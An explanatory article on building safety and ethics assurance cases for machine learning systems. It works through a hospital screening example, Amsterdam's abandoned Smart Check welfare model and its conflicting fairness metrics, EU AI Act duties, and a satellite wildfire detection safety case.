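# Combining fairness, explainability, performance and causal methods into safety and ethics arguments for machine learning systems

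## What the four kinds of methods measure, and what a safety or ethics claim requires

Machine learning fits a computer program to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. The fitted program, called a *model*, takes data about a case and returns a prediction, a score or a recommended action. Hospitals use models to identify patients at risk, city governments use them to choose benefit applications for inspection, and carmakers use them to recognise pedestrians. Mistakes in these uses can hurt people, so anyone who builds, buys or regulates such a system needs grounds for thinking it is good enough to use.

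Researchers examine models with four largely separate kinds of methods. *Performance measures* count how often a model is right. *Fairness metrics* compare its outputs or errors across groups of people. *Explanation methods* describe which inputs, examples or rules account for an output. *Causal inference* estimates what would happen if someone acted differently. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) surveyed the available tools and found them useful individually but a "disorganised toolbox" as a collection.

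*Assurance* is the work of establishing justified confidence that a system has a stated property in its context of use. Fairness, explainability, performance and causal methods can all contribute to that work. A numerical example is the easiest way to see how much they contribute.

### Performance

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients for a condition that 3% of them have. The model's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of people without the condition whom it leaves alone, is also 90%. The counts then follow:

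| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 97 | 124 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 873 | 876 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a *confusion matrix*. The *false positive rate* is 97/970, or 10%. *Precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 27/124, or about 22%. *Accuracy*, the share of all cases the model gets right, is 90%. A model that never flagged anyone would be 97% accurate but find none of the 30 patients.

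Precision also depends on where the hospital uses the model, even if the model itself doesn't change. On a ward where 30% of patients have the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity give 270 correct flags and 70 wrong ones, so precision rises to 79%.

Whether 97 wrong flags are too many depends on how much harm a wrong flag does compared with a missed case, and the data can't settle that. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses 32 measures and separates those that describe statistical performance from those that weigh the harms of errors. It argues that statistical measures cannot settle whether anyone should use a model in practice. Its example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold for advanced surgery is a 10% probability, which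 means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%. A 40% threshold means accepting at most three unnecessary operations for every two malignant tumours treated.

Those two trades lead to opposite decisions when applied to the same screening table. If one found case is worth nine needless follow-ups, the 27 correct flags are worth 243, which outweighs the 97 wrong ones, so the hospital gains by using the model. If one found case is worth only one and a half, the correct flags are worth 40.5, which is less than 97, and the hospital would do better to flag nobody.

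### Fairness

A fairness metric splits the table by group and compares the rates. Suppose 720 of the patients speak the local language at home and 280 do not. In the first group, 20 have the condition and the model finds 18. In the second, 10 have it and the model finds 9. Sensitivity is 90% for both groups. But among patients without the condition, the model flags 49 of 700 in the first group (7%) and 48 of 270 in the second (18%). These counts add up to those in the table above, where the overall false positive rate of 10% looked unremarkable.

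The procedure is to choose a rate, compute it for each group, and take the difference or ratio. Choosing the rate is the hard part, because closing the gap in one rate can open a gap in another. Measuring the gap of 11 percentage points also doesn't identify its cause. The second group's records may be less complete, or interpreters may have been absent when staff took the histories. Burr and Leslie criticize many assurance frameworks for starting too late to catch such problems, because historical and social bias enters before anyone extracts data or trains a model.

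### Explanation

*Feature attribution* divides a model's output among its inputs. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, each input contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Suppose a risk score averages 0.2 and rises by 0.1 for each unit of a blood marker and by 0.01 for each year of age. A patient has a marker level of 7, where the average is 4, and is 60 years old, where the average is 50. The marker contributes 0.3 and age contributes 0.1, which added to the average of 0.2 gives a score of 0.6. More complex models lack a fixed weight for each input, so attribution methods estimate the contributions, for instance by changing inputs and recording how the output changes.

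A *counterfactual example* is a similar case that would have received a different output. A model that flags every score above 0.5 would not have flagged this patient at a marker level of 6.

Both results describe the model, and neither is evidence that lowering the marker would make the patient healthier, because the marker may be a by-product of the disease. An explanation also has to suit its audience. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) requires explanations used in a safety argument to have a format that is appropriate and meaningful for the person who receives them.

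### Causal inference

Write Y for an outcome, such as surviving six months (Y = 1), and T for a treatment. Y₁ is the outcome if doctors give the treatment and Y₀ the outcome if they withhold it. For patients with some feature x, the effect of treatment is

P(Y₁ = 1 | x) − P(Y₀ = 1 | x).

Hospital records show the difference in survival between patients who received the treatment and patients who did not, which can differ from the treatment's effect. If doctors mostly treat the sickest patients, treated patients may die more often even when the treatment helps. Severity is then a *confounder*, a factor that influences both a decision and its outcome and so distorts the apparent effect of the decision. Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with treatment (Y₁) and without it (Y₀), so researchers need either a randomised trial or assumptions about what influenced the doctors' choices.

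The distinction matters even for a model that only predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy, which has side-effects, to fewer end-stage cancer patients. The centre reserves it for patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts from tumour growth rate that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, but those tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore treats patients who gain little and turns away those who would have benefited.

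In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 60% chance of surviving six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 40% chance with radiotherapy but 20% without it. The centre used to treat everyone but now treats only patients whose predicted chance is above 50%, so those with fast-growing tumours go untreated. Average survival falls from 50% to 40%, but the model's *AUC* rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. A team monitoring only AUC would report an improvement.

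Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a non-trivial class of models behaves this way in a simple setting with one binary feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. They also prove a result about *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for the decision. The proofs do not establish how often these problems occur in real hospitals, but they show that a model's predicting well is not enough to conclude that using it helps.

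### From a property of a model to a claim about a system

A confusion matrix can show that a model has 90% sensitivity on the test set, but showing that a screening service is acceptably safe for patients at a particular hospital takes much more evidence. The safety claim is about a system, meaning the model together with its software, hardware, users and procedures.

A safety claim needs a context. Habli and colleagues cite a study of intravenous infusions in intensive care, where the official procedure requires nurses to wait for a written prescription. In an emergency, nurses sometimes start the drug on a doctor's verbal instruction, and the prescription is written afterwards. An automated system that required an electronic prescription first could prevent them from doing this, however accurate its model was.

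The claim must also identify the affected people and the *hazards*, the system states or events that can lead to harm. The matrix does not show who is harmed or how badly. The 3 missed patients might be treated a week late, or they might die. The 97 wrongly flagged patients might have a short scan, or a biopsy that causes complications. People not counted in the matrix can also be affected, such as patients whose appointments are delayed because the 124 flagged patients have filled the clinic.

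A safety claim also needs a standard of acceptability. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed six British industries and found that all of them require operators to reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*. The idea goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. An operator must reduce a risk unless the money or effort required is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test applies to the tolerable range of risks, between those too great to accept at all and those small enough to leave alone. The screening service might fail this standard even with excellent metrics. If a cheap second check by a nurse would catch two of the three missed patients, the hospital has to explain why it has not introduced one.

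### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. A *safety case* is an assurance case about safety. Unlike a folder of test reports, it has to explain why the information it contains is enough, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out.

Safety cases come from British nuclear regulation. In 1957 a reactor at Windscale, built to produce plutonium, caught fire. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) presents the accident as an example of why engineers must examine the risks that arise when several complex systems, each with its own risks, are combined. Parliament responded to the fire with the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965. Sujan and colleagues trace both nuclear site licensing and the duty to produce a safety case to this legislation,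 and Habli and colleagues say safety cases were first adopted in 1965. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the Act did not apply to Windscale at first because the new inspectorate covered only civilian power production.

According to the same history, the inspectorate stopped construction of reactors at Hartlepool in the early 1970s because one inspector was unhappy with the boiler design, and the redesign took nearly 18 months. Worried about more late demands, the national electricity utility began submitting a preliminary safety report before building.

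Other industries followed after disasters of their own. The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, and a public inquiry led to safety cases offshore. Railways adopted them in the 1990s, during privatisation and after a fatal fire and a derailment. Regulators were also moving from prescribing technical requirements and checking compliance to setting a goal and leaving the operator to argue that the system meets it. This newer approach suits technology that changes faster than written standards, as machine learning does.

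Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements:

- A *goal* (a rectangle) is a claim.
- A *strategy* (a parallelogram) describes the reasoning that connects a claim to the smaller claims beneath it.
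- A *solution* (a circle) is a reference to an item of evidence.
- A *context* supplies information that fixes the scope or the terms of a claim.
- An *assumption* (an oval marked A) is a statement left deliberately without support.
- A *justification* (an oval marked J) gives the reason for a claim or a strategy.

One kind of arrow means "supported by" and another means "in the context of". A context or an assumption applies to everything below the point where it attaches. Loops are not allowed, so no claim can support itself. The notation makes an argument easier to inspect but doesn't make it true. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) illustrates this limit with a military aircraft whose safety case missed the fire risk that killed 14 people.

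An *argument pattern* is a reusable template of claims with blanks to fill. Burr and Leslie quote one such claim, from a pattern by Ward and Habli, with the blanks in brackets: "The {ML Model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}." Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "sufficiently" means. The GSN standard requires a pattern's diagram to come with a description of the pattern's intent, the circumstances in which it applies and the work that remains after someone has filled it in. Burr and Leslie add that patterns usually generalise from a set of similar cases, so one built for financial software may not suit a medical device.

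### A four-line argument for the screening model

Here is a minimal safety argument for the hospital, in words.

| Line | Do the metrics support it? |
|---|---|
| 1. On the test patients, the model flags 90% of those with the condition and 10% of those without. | Yes. |
| 2. This hospital's patients resemble the test patients, and staff follow up every flag in time. | No. This needs admission records and observation of the wards. |
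| 3. The harm from missed cases and needless follow-ups is as low as reasonably practicable. | In part. The metrics supply the counts, 3 and 97 per 1,000, but not the severity of the harm or the cost of reducing it. |
| 4. The screening service is therefore acceptably safe for patients at this hospital. | No. It depends on lines 1 to 3 and on a case that together they are enough. |

In GSN, line 4 would be the top goal and the other lines would be its supporting goals. The test report would appear beneath line 1 as a solution. Lines 2 and 3 would each have a hollow diamond, which marks a claim that still lacks an argument.

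The other kinds of methods can supply some of the missing evidence. Error rates by group are relevant to line 3 because they show which groups receive the needless follow-ups. A causal estimate of whether early follow-up improves outcomes is also relevant to line 3. If it does not, the 27 correct flags bring no benefit to weigh against the 97 wrong ones. Explanations might support line 2, provided someone tests whether they change what staff do with a flag. None of these results is enough on its own to support line 4.

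Even a complete assurance case gives *defeasible* reasons, which are good until further information overturns them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call a doubt or challenge to such a case a *defeater*, and they want outsiders to look for defeaters because developers have blind spots about their own systems. A challenge can target a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference between them. An audit might find ten missed cases per 1,000 patients, which contradicts the count in line 3. A reviewer might discover that the test set contains wrong diagnoses, which undermines the evidence for line 1. Or the test might be sound but come from a different hospital with younger patients, in which case the evidence is valid but the inference from it to a claim about this hospital fails. *Defeater Cards* (2026) includes this mismatch between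 the scope of the evidence and the claim among its examples of defeaters. The GSN standard warns that people easily attack valid evidence when they should attack the inference drawn from it. Its 2021 version added a dashed "challenges" arrow and a cross for any element or link that a challenge has defeated.

An argument can also fail over time. Patients, equipment and treatment habits change, and a model fitted to old data gradually performs worse on new cases, which is called *model drift*. Line 2 could become false within a year even if nobody changes the software.

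### Safety and ethical acceptability

Suppose the hospital does all this work and line 4 holds. Patients who do not speak the local language at home are 28% of those screened, but they receive half of the needless follow-ups and a third of the correct flags. If a follow-up is a harmless half-hour scan, a safety case could leave out this imbalance, but it would still be reasonable to object to it.

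A claim of *ethical acceptability* covers objections of this kind. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) defines the use of a system as ethically acceptable if the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it in the intended context. An objection defeats the claim only if it is reasonable, given who gains from the system, who carries the remaining risk and whose control over their own life the system restricts.

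Porter and colleagues treat safety as one part of ethics. They observe that engineers tend to see ethics as an addition to safety, but they argue that every safety concern is an ethical one because avoiding harm is an ethical concern, while many ethical concerns have nothing to do with safety. This difference matters in practice. Burr and Leslie cite guidance on machine learning safety under which a property such as interpretability counts as a safety requirement only if it is clearly linked to a safety outcome. A patient's interest in understanding why a computer singled them out might never meet that condition, even though it is directly relevant to consent.

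The reversal is persuasive, partly because the engineers' own standard already includes an ethical judgement. British Rail carried out a cost-benefit analysis of automatic train protection and concluded that the costs far outweighed the benefits. Sujan and colleagues report much criticism of the decision not to install it across the network. They also report an ethical objection to the principle behind such decisions: an operator that declines a safety measure because of its price has accepted that some preventable accidents will happen. One can reject that objection, as British regulators in effect do, but further testing could not resolve it.

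## Amsterdam's welfare screening model and the limits of fairness tests

In 2019, the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to examine more closely. The city tested the model for bias, corrected some of what it found, and ran the model on live applications in 2023. New biases appeared, and the city abandoned the project. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector AI. Smart Check is unusually well documented because the city gave its code and aggregate results to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which ran its own analysis.

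Amsterdam had reasons to be careful. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the state used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam later told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

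### The model and its training data

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find errors. The city projected that this would save €2.4 million a year.

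The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which calculates a separate contribution to the score for each input. Training starts with all contributions at zero. For each input in turn, the algorithm fits a very small decision tree that uses only that input to predict the remaining error, then adds a fraction of the tree's output to that input's contribution. After many rounds, each input has a curve that gives its contribution at every value. Some versions add curves for pairs of inputs. The program adds up an applicant's contributions and converts the sum s into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

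Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, which corresponds to a sum of 0.24. In an invented case, the starting value is 0.05, the number of addresses on file adds 0.30, earlier benefits add 0.15, assets subtract 0.20 and everything else cancels out. The sum is 0.30 and the score is 0.57, so the model flags the application. If the number of addresses had contributed nothing, the score would have been 0.50 and the model would not have flagged it. This breakdown accounts exactly for the score but, like other explanation methods, doesn't show whether the number of addresses is a good reason to investigate anyone.

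The 15 inputs included earlier benefits, assets and addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. These exclusions could not guarantee equal treatment, because the remaining inputs can still differ between groups. For example, a recent immigrant may well have a different address history from someone who has always lived in the city.

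The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

### Choosing a fairness metric

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. Lighthouse Reports calculated this share for the original model, along with the false positive rate and two other common metrics.

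| Metric | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ those not needing investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off than Dutch applicants on the city's metric and 70% worse off on the false positive rate. Dutch applicants were worse off on the false discovery rate, because a larger proportion of the flags against them were wrong. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought the metric measured the efficiency of the predictions more than their effect on vulnerable groups.

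The false positive share is also easier to compute, because the city only had to investigate the people the model flagged. The false positive rate requires knowing how many unflagged people had made no error as well, and investigators had never examined most of them.

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do, and found the opposite pattern, with women and Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often.

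### Reweighting

The team responded with *reweighting*, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the data contain 500 Western applicants, 200 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 500 non-Western applicants, 300 of them with that label. A model can then reduce its errors by raising the score for any input common among non-Western applicants. Reweighting could count each labelled Western case as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western case as 0.83, giving each group a weighted total of 250. Swapping the two weights for the remaining cases also gives 250 in each group, so nationality no longer predicts the label. The city moved its weights in the same directions.

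Reweighting does not identify which of the old labels were wrong. The weights corrected a mistake if biased casework had produced the difference between the groups, but if the difference was real, they made the model less accurate in order to share a burden more evenly. Both aims are defensible, but they need different justifications.

The procedure gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, which was the chosen metric. In internal testing, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, men were still at a disadvantage, and other disparities grew. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened. The gap in false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially.

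When the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall pattern was the same. An assurance case that cited the bias report would have relied on a result that the city could no longer reproduce exactly.

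### Why the metrics conflict

The growing gap in false discovery rate has a mathematical explanation. Let p be a group's *base rate*, the share of its members whose applications warrant investigation. The true positive rate (TPR) is the same as sensitivity, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the same as precision. The false discovery rate is 1 − PPV.

In a group of N people, the model correctly flags TP = TPR × p × N. A fraction PPV of all flags is correct, so the number of wrong flags is FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who did not need investigating gives the false positive rate:

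FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people both have PPV = 0.5 and TPR = 0.6.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant investigation | 200 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 120 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 240 |
| Do not warrant investigation | 800 | 600 |
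| False positive rate | 15% | 40% |

To cut the false positive rate from 40% to 15% in the group with the higher base rate, the model could wrongly flag only 90 people there. If it still found 240 real errors, its precision would be 73% in that group and 50% in the other, so a flag would indicate a different chance of error in each group. If its precision stayed at 50%, it could find only 90 of the 400 errors, a sensitivity of 22.5% against 60% in the other group. The false positive rate, precision and sensitivity can all be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal, the model never flags anyone wrongly, or it finds no errors.

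A more accurate model wrongly flags fewer people in every group and can narrow the gaps in both false positive rate and false discovery rate. Narrowing one gap conflicts with narrowing the other when accuracy is limited, as it was here. Lighthouse Reports compares the situation to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another, which is a stronger claim than the equation supports.

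The equation can also be applied to the real figures in the table. The model wrongly flagged 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, or 25.9% of those who did not need investigating. Applicants who did not need investigating therefore made up 53% of the Dutch group, so its base rate was 47%. The same calculation gives 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Combining the Dutch base rate with the non-Dutch precision and sensitivity gives a false positive rate of 26%, almost the same as the Dutch rate. Arithmetically, the difference in base rates accounts for almost the whole gap in false positive rates. But the base rates come from labels that caseworkers and investigators assigned, and they may differ from the true rates of error.

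### The live pilot

The city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023 (accounts differ on the months). According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations mostly increased, and the chance of finding an application that warranted one barely changed. The bias had also switched direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

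The city's own research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because it is unclear what the model was compared with. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing every application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports describes the model as fully replacing the old screening, which would leave only caseworkers' earlier results on other applicants for comparison. In that case, a change in who applied could look like a change in performance, so neither the favourable nor the unfavourable verdict would be secure.

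In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that it would prevent unintended discrimination. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted perhaps 12 more months of testing. More data would have reduced the uncertainty, but no finite test could eliminate it.

### Possible causes of the reversal

One possible cause of the bias is how the city obtained its labels. Researchers use the term *selective labels* when the outcome is known only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. Imagine two groups of 1,000 applicants, each with 100 faulty applications. Caseworkers investigate 100 people in group A, often on weak suspicion, and find 47 faulty applications. In group B they investigate only 50, on stronger grounds, and find 30. The true error rate is 10% in both groups, but in the investigation records it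 is 47% for A and 60% for B. A model trained on those records would learn to treat B as riskier.

This invented example fits several of the known facts. Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often, Dutch applicants had the lower rate of positive labels, and the first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. But the labels fit equally well with another possibility, raised by Lighthouse Reports, that investigators were too ready to label non-Dutch applicants' files investigation-worthy. The existing records cannot distinguish between the two explanations. To do that, the city would have to investigate a random sample of all applications, ideally with nationality hidden from the investigators. This would subject people whom nobody suspected to investigation, a burden the city was trying to reduce.

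The change in population is easier to examine, and it probably explains the excess flags. Half the training cases were positive, so the model's scores were far too high for ordinary applicants. If 7% of applications warrant investigation and nothing else differs from the training data, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of about 9%. (The odds at 0.56 are 1.27, and multiplying by 7/93 gives odds of 0.096.) This estimate is rough because the 7% is the rate at which caseworkers flagged applications. Still, it agrees with Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that the threshold was too low, and raising the threshold would have been simple.

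A threshold that is too low for everyone doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. The direction might have changed if, for example, Dutch applicants in 2023 had more complicated address histories than those in the earlier test. Checking this would require individual records, which data protection law prevented the city from sharing. The city could still check for itself, or let outsiders check using the method described in Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, in which the journalists sent their code to officials, who ran it on the real data and returned aggregate results.

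Chance could also explain the gap, and group counts are enough to assess this. As an illustration with an invented split and invented flagging rates, suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the 800 men and 146 of the 800 women, which is 22% more. The gap is 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 6.9, so it is compatible with no underlying difference. The city's "inconclusive" describes such evidence better than either "biased" or "fair". Higher flagging rates would make the same 22% more convincing. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 5.8 and exclude zero.

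The shortage of data is worse for groups defined by more than one characteristic. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to women with a migration background, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. The tables that the city supplied cover one characteristic at a time, so they cannot be used to check this. Tables that combined characteristics would soon have very few people in each group. Four age bands, two genders, three categories of nationality and three of parenthood make 72 groups, with an average of about 22 applicants each in the pilot. FairBench's *Full reports*, part of the documentation for a fairness-testing tool, shows an example in which one intersection contains a single person and the results for it are noise.

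### The objection that the system was disproportionate

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. The council considered age a discriminatory risk factor, and the team removed age and some other variables from the model. The council also objected to the lack of democratic control, and called it "disproportionate" to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications are fraudulent.

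The Council's objection would apply even to a perfect model. If the city flagged exactly the 30 fraudulent applications in every 1,000, it would still have run the other 970 people's data through a fraud algorithm. A low base rate also makes screening harder. In the hospital example, where 3% of patients had the condition, most flags were wrong. Smart Check also looked for errors that were not fraud, so its real base rate was higher than the rate of fraud alone.

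No fairness metric measures whether that is justified. The city addressed proportionality in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, arguing that a more accurate model would lead to fewer needless investigations. This is a claim about performance, and a disputed one after the pilot, whereas the Council was asking whether the city should be profiling all applicants at all. The entry, last changed in September 2025, gives the model's status as "out of use" but still lists its expected advantages in fairness and accuracy.

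Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that by stopping the pilot the city had chosen to return to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ending the pilot ended the discrimination, but a weak reply to the Council. Anke van der Vliet, a Council member, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the Council had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living and the distrust that welfare recipients face. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but do not claim them.

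Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and recommends that states prohibit risk profiling in social security. It argues partly that technical fixes can never completely remove bias from such systems. That is plausible, but bias can't be completely removed from caseworkers' decisions either, so the argument does not establish that caseworkers should do the screening instead. Amnesty's better argument is that profiling selects people because they resemble past offenders. A caseworker who notices that an applicant's bank statement contradicts the form has evidence about that applicant, whereas a high score based on previous addresses is evidence only about people with similar histories. Caseworkers may also rely on stereotypes, and the city's own figures suggest that they did.

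If the city had made an explicit fairness argument, like the one researchers have since built for a model that predicts high blood pressure, it would have had to write these disagreements down. It would have had to defend the claim that profiling every applicant was proportionate, and explain why an equal false positive share was the right standard for the people being profiled. The bias tests could then have supported the part of the argument they were relevant to.

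### What the EU AI Act would have required

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, imposes separate duties on *high-risk* systems. Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists access to essential services among the fields concerned, and the Act's Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for public assistance benefits. Smart Check would very probably have qualified as high-risk. The Act's exception for preparatory tasks does not extend to systems that profile people, so the city probably could not have avoided these duties by arguing that the model only prepared a human decision. Since Amsterdam both built and used the model, it would have had the duties of a provider and of a deployer.

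The risk management duty in Article 9 (European Union, 2024) covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. It requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Amsterdam had defined its metric, but it would also have needed thresholds, such as a maximum gap between groups and a rule for deciding when a sample is large enough to judge that gap. With such a rule, the city would have known before the pilot whether 1,600 applications were enough to judge the gap.

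The data requirements would have been harder to meet. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, quotes the requirement that data sets be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The European Union's *Article 10* (2024) also requires them to take account of the setting in which the system will operate. Records of investigated people, more than half of them positive, poorly represent a population in which caseworkers flag 7%. The city would have had to correct for this mismatch or explain why it did not matter.

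Providers must also look for bias in their data and take steps to correct it, which can require sensitive information that they would otherwise avoid holding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the Act. The article allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, if other data will not do. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass them to other parties, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. The city therefore could not simply give journalists a copy, though running their tests itself and returning only totals looks easier to fit within the rule.

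The transparency duty requires a system's instructions to help users interpret the output and understand its limitations. An explainable boosting machine makes part of this easy. Human oversight requires people who can disregard the output and who know about *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Smart Check did well on oversight, at least on paper. One employee checked each flag, another carried out any investigation and a third made the final decision, and the city planned training on automation bias. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, declared in the instructions, but it doesn't set a figure or specify which fairness metric to use. A city could satisfy all these duties and still have to work out whether the combined evidence justified using the system.

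None of them applies yet. The amending regulation moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. The rules apply to systems already in service by then only after a significant change of design. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

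The Act will also require public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow and how people will oversee the system. Proportionality is not on that list, but European data protection law already requires an assessment of it for risky processing of personal data. Amsterdam carried out such an assessment, and its data protection officer and the city's Personal Data Commission approved the project. A court can still find an officially approved system unlawful. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for identifying possible welfare fraud. *Applied and Filtered* notes that the court found SyRI unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

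## From hazard to accuracy requirement in satellite wildfire detection

Amsterdam set no limit on how large the gap between groups could be. Safety engineers derive such limits from hazards by setting requirements that would control each hazard, then deciding what errors the model can make. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, did this for a neural network that detects wildfires from orbit. They describe the result as the first fully developed safety case for a machine learning component.

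### The satellites and the alert chain

Fire services can already get satellite alerts from NASA's Fire Information for Resource Management System (FIRMS). The satellites it uses pass over a given place every 14 hours to two days, and an alert then takes about three hours to reach the ground. In the worst case, the alert arrives 51 hours after the fire becomes visible.

The University of York and Craft Prospect, a space company in Glasgow, designed a faster service using eight small satellites, with Oregon as the first region. Each satellite carries a camera that records visible and infrared light. Onboard software cuts each image into tiles, and the neural network labels every pixel as fire or not fire, producing a *mask* that outlines any fire in the image. The satellite then sends a text alert with the fire's location and the time of detection to a ground station, which passes it to the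 fire service.

Running the network on board saves time because a full image is 20.4 megabytes and an alert is only 5 kilobytes. A radio link that needs eight minutes to send 30 images can send 30 alerts in 0.12 seconds. According to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*, the project finished with tests in a mission simulator, so all its evidence comes from stored images.

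### From two hazards to requirements on the model

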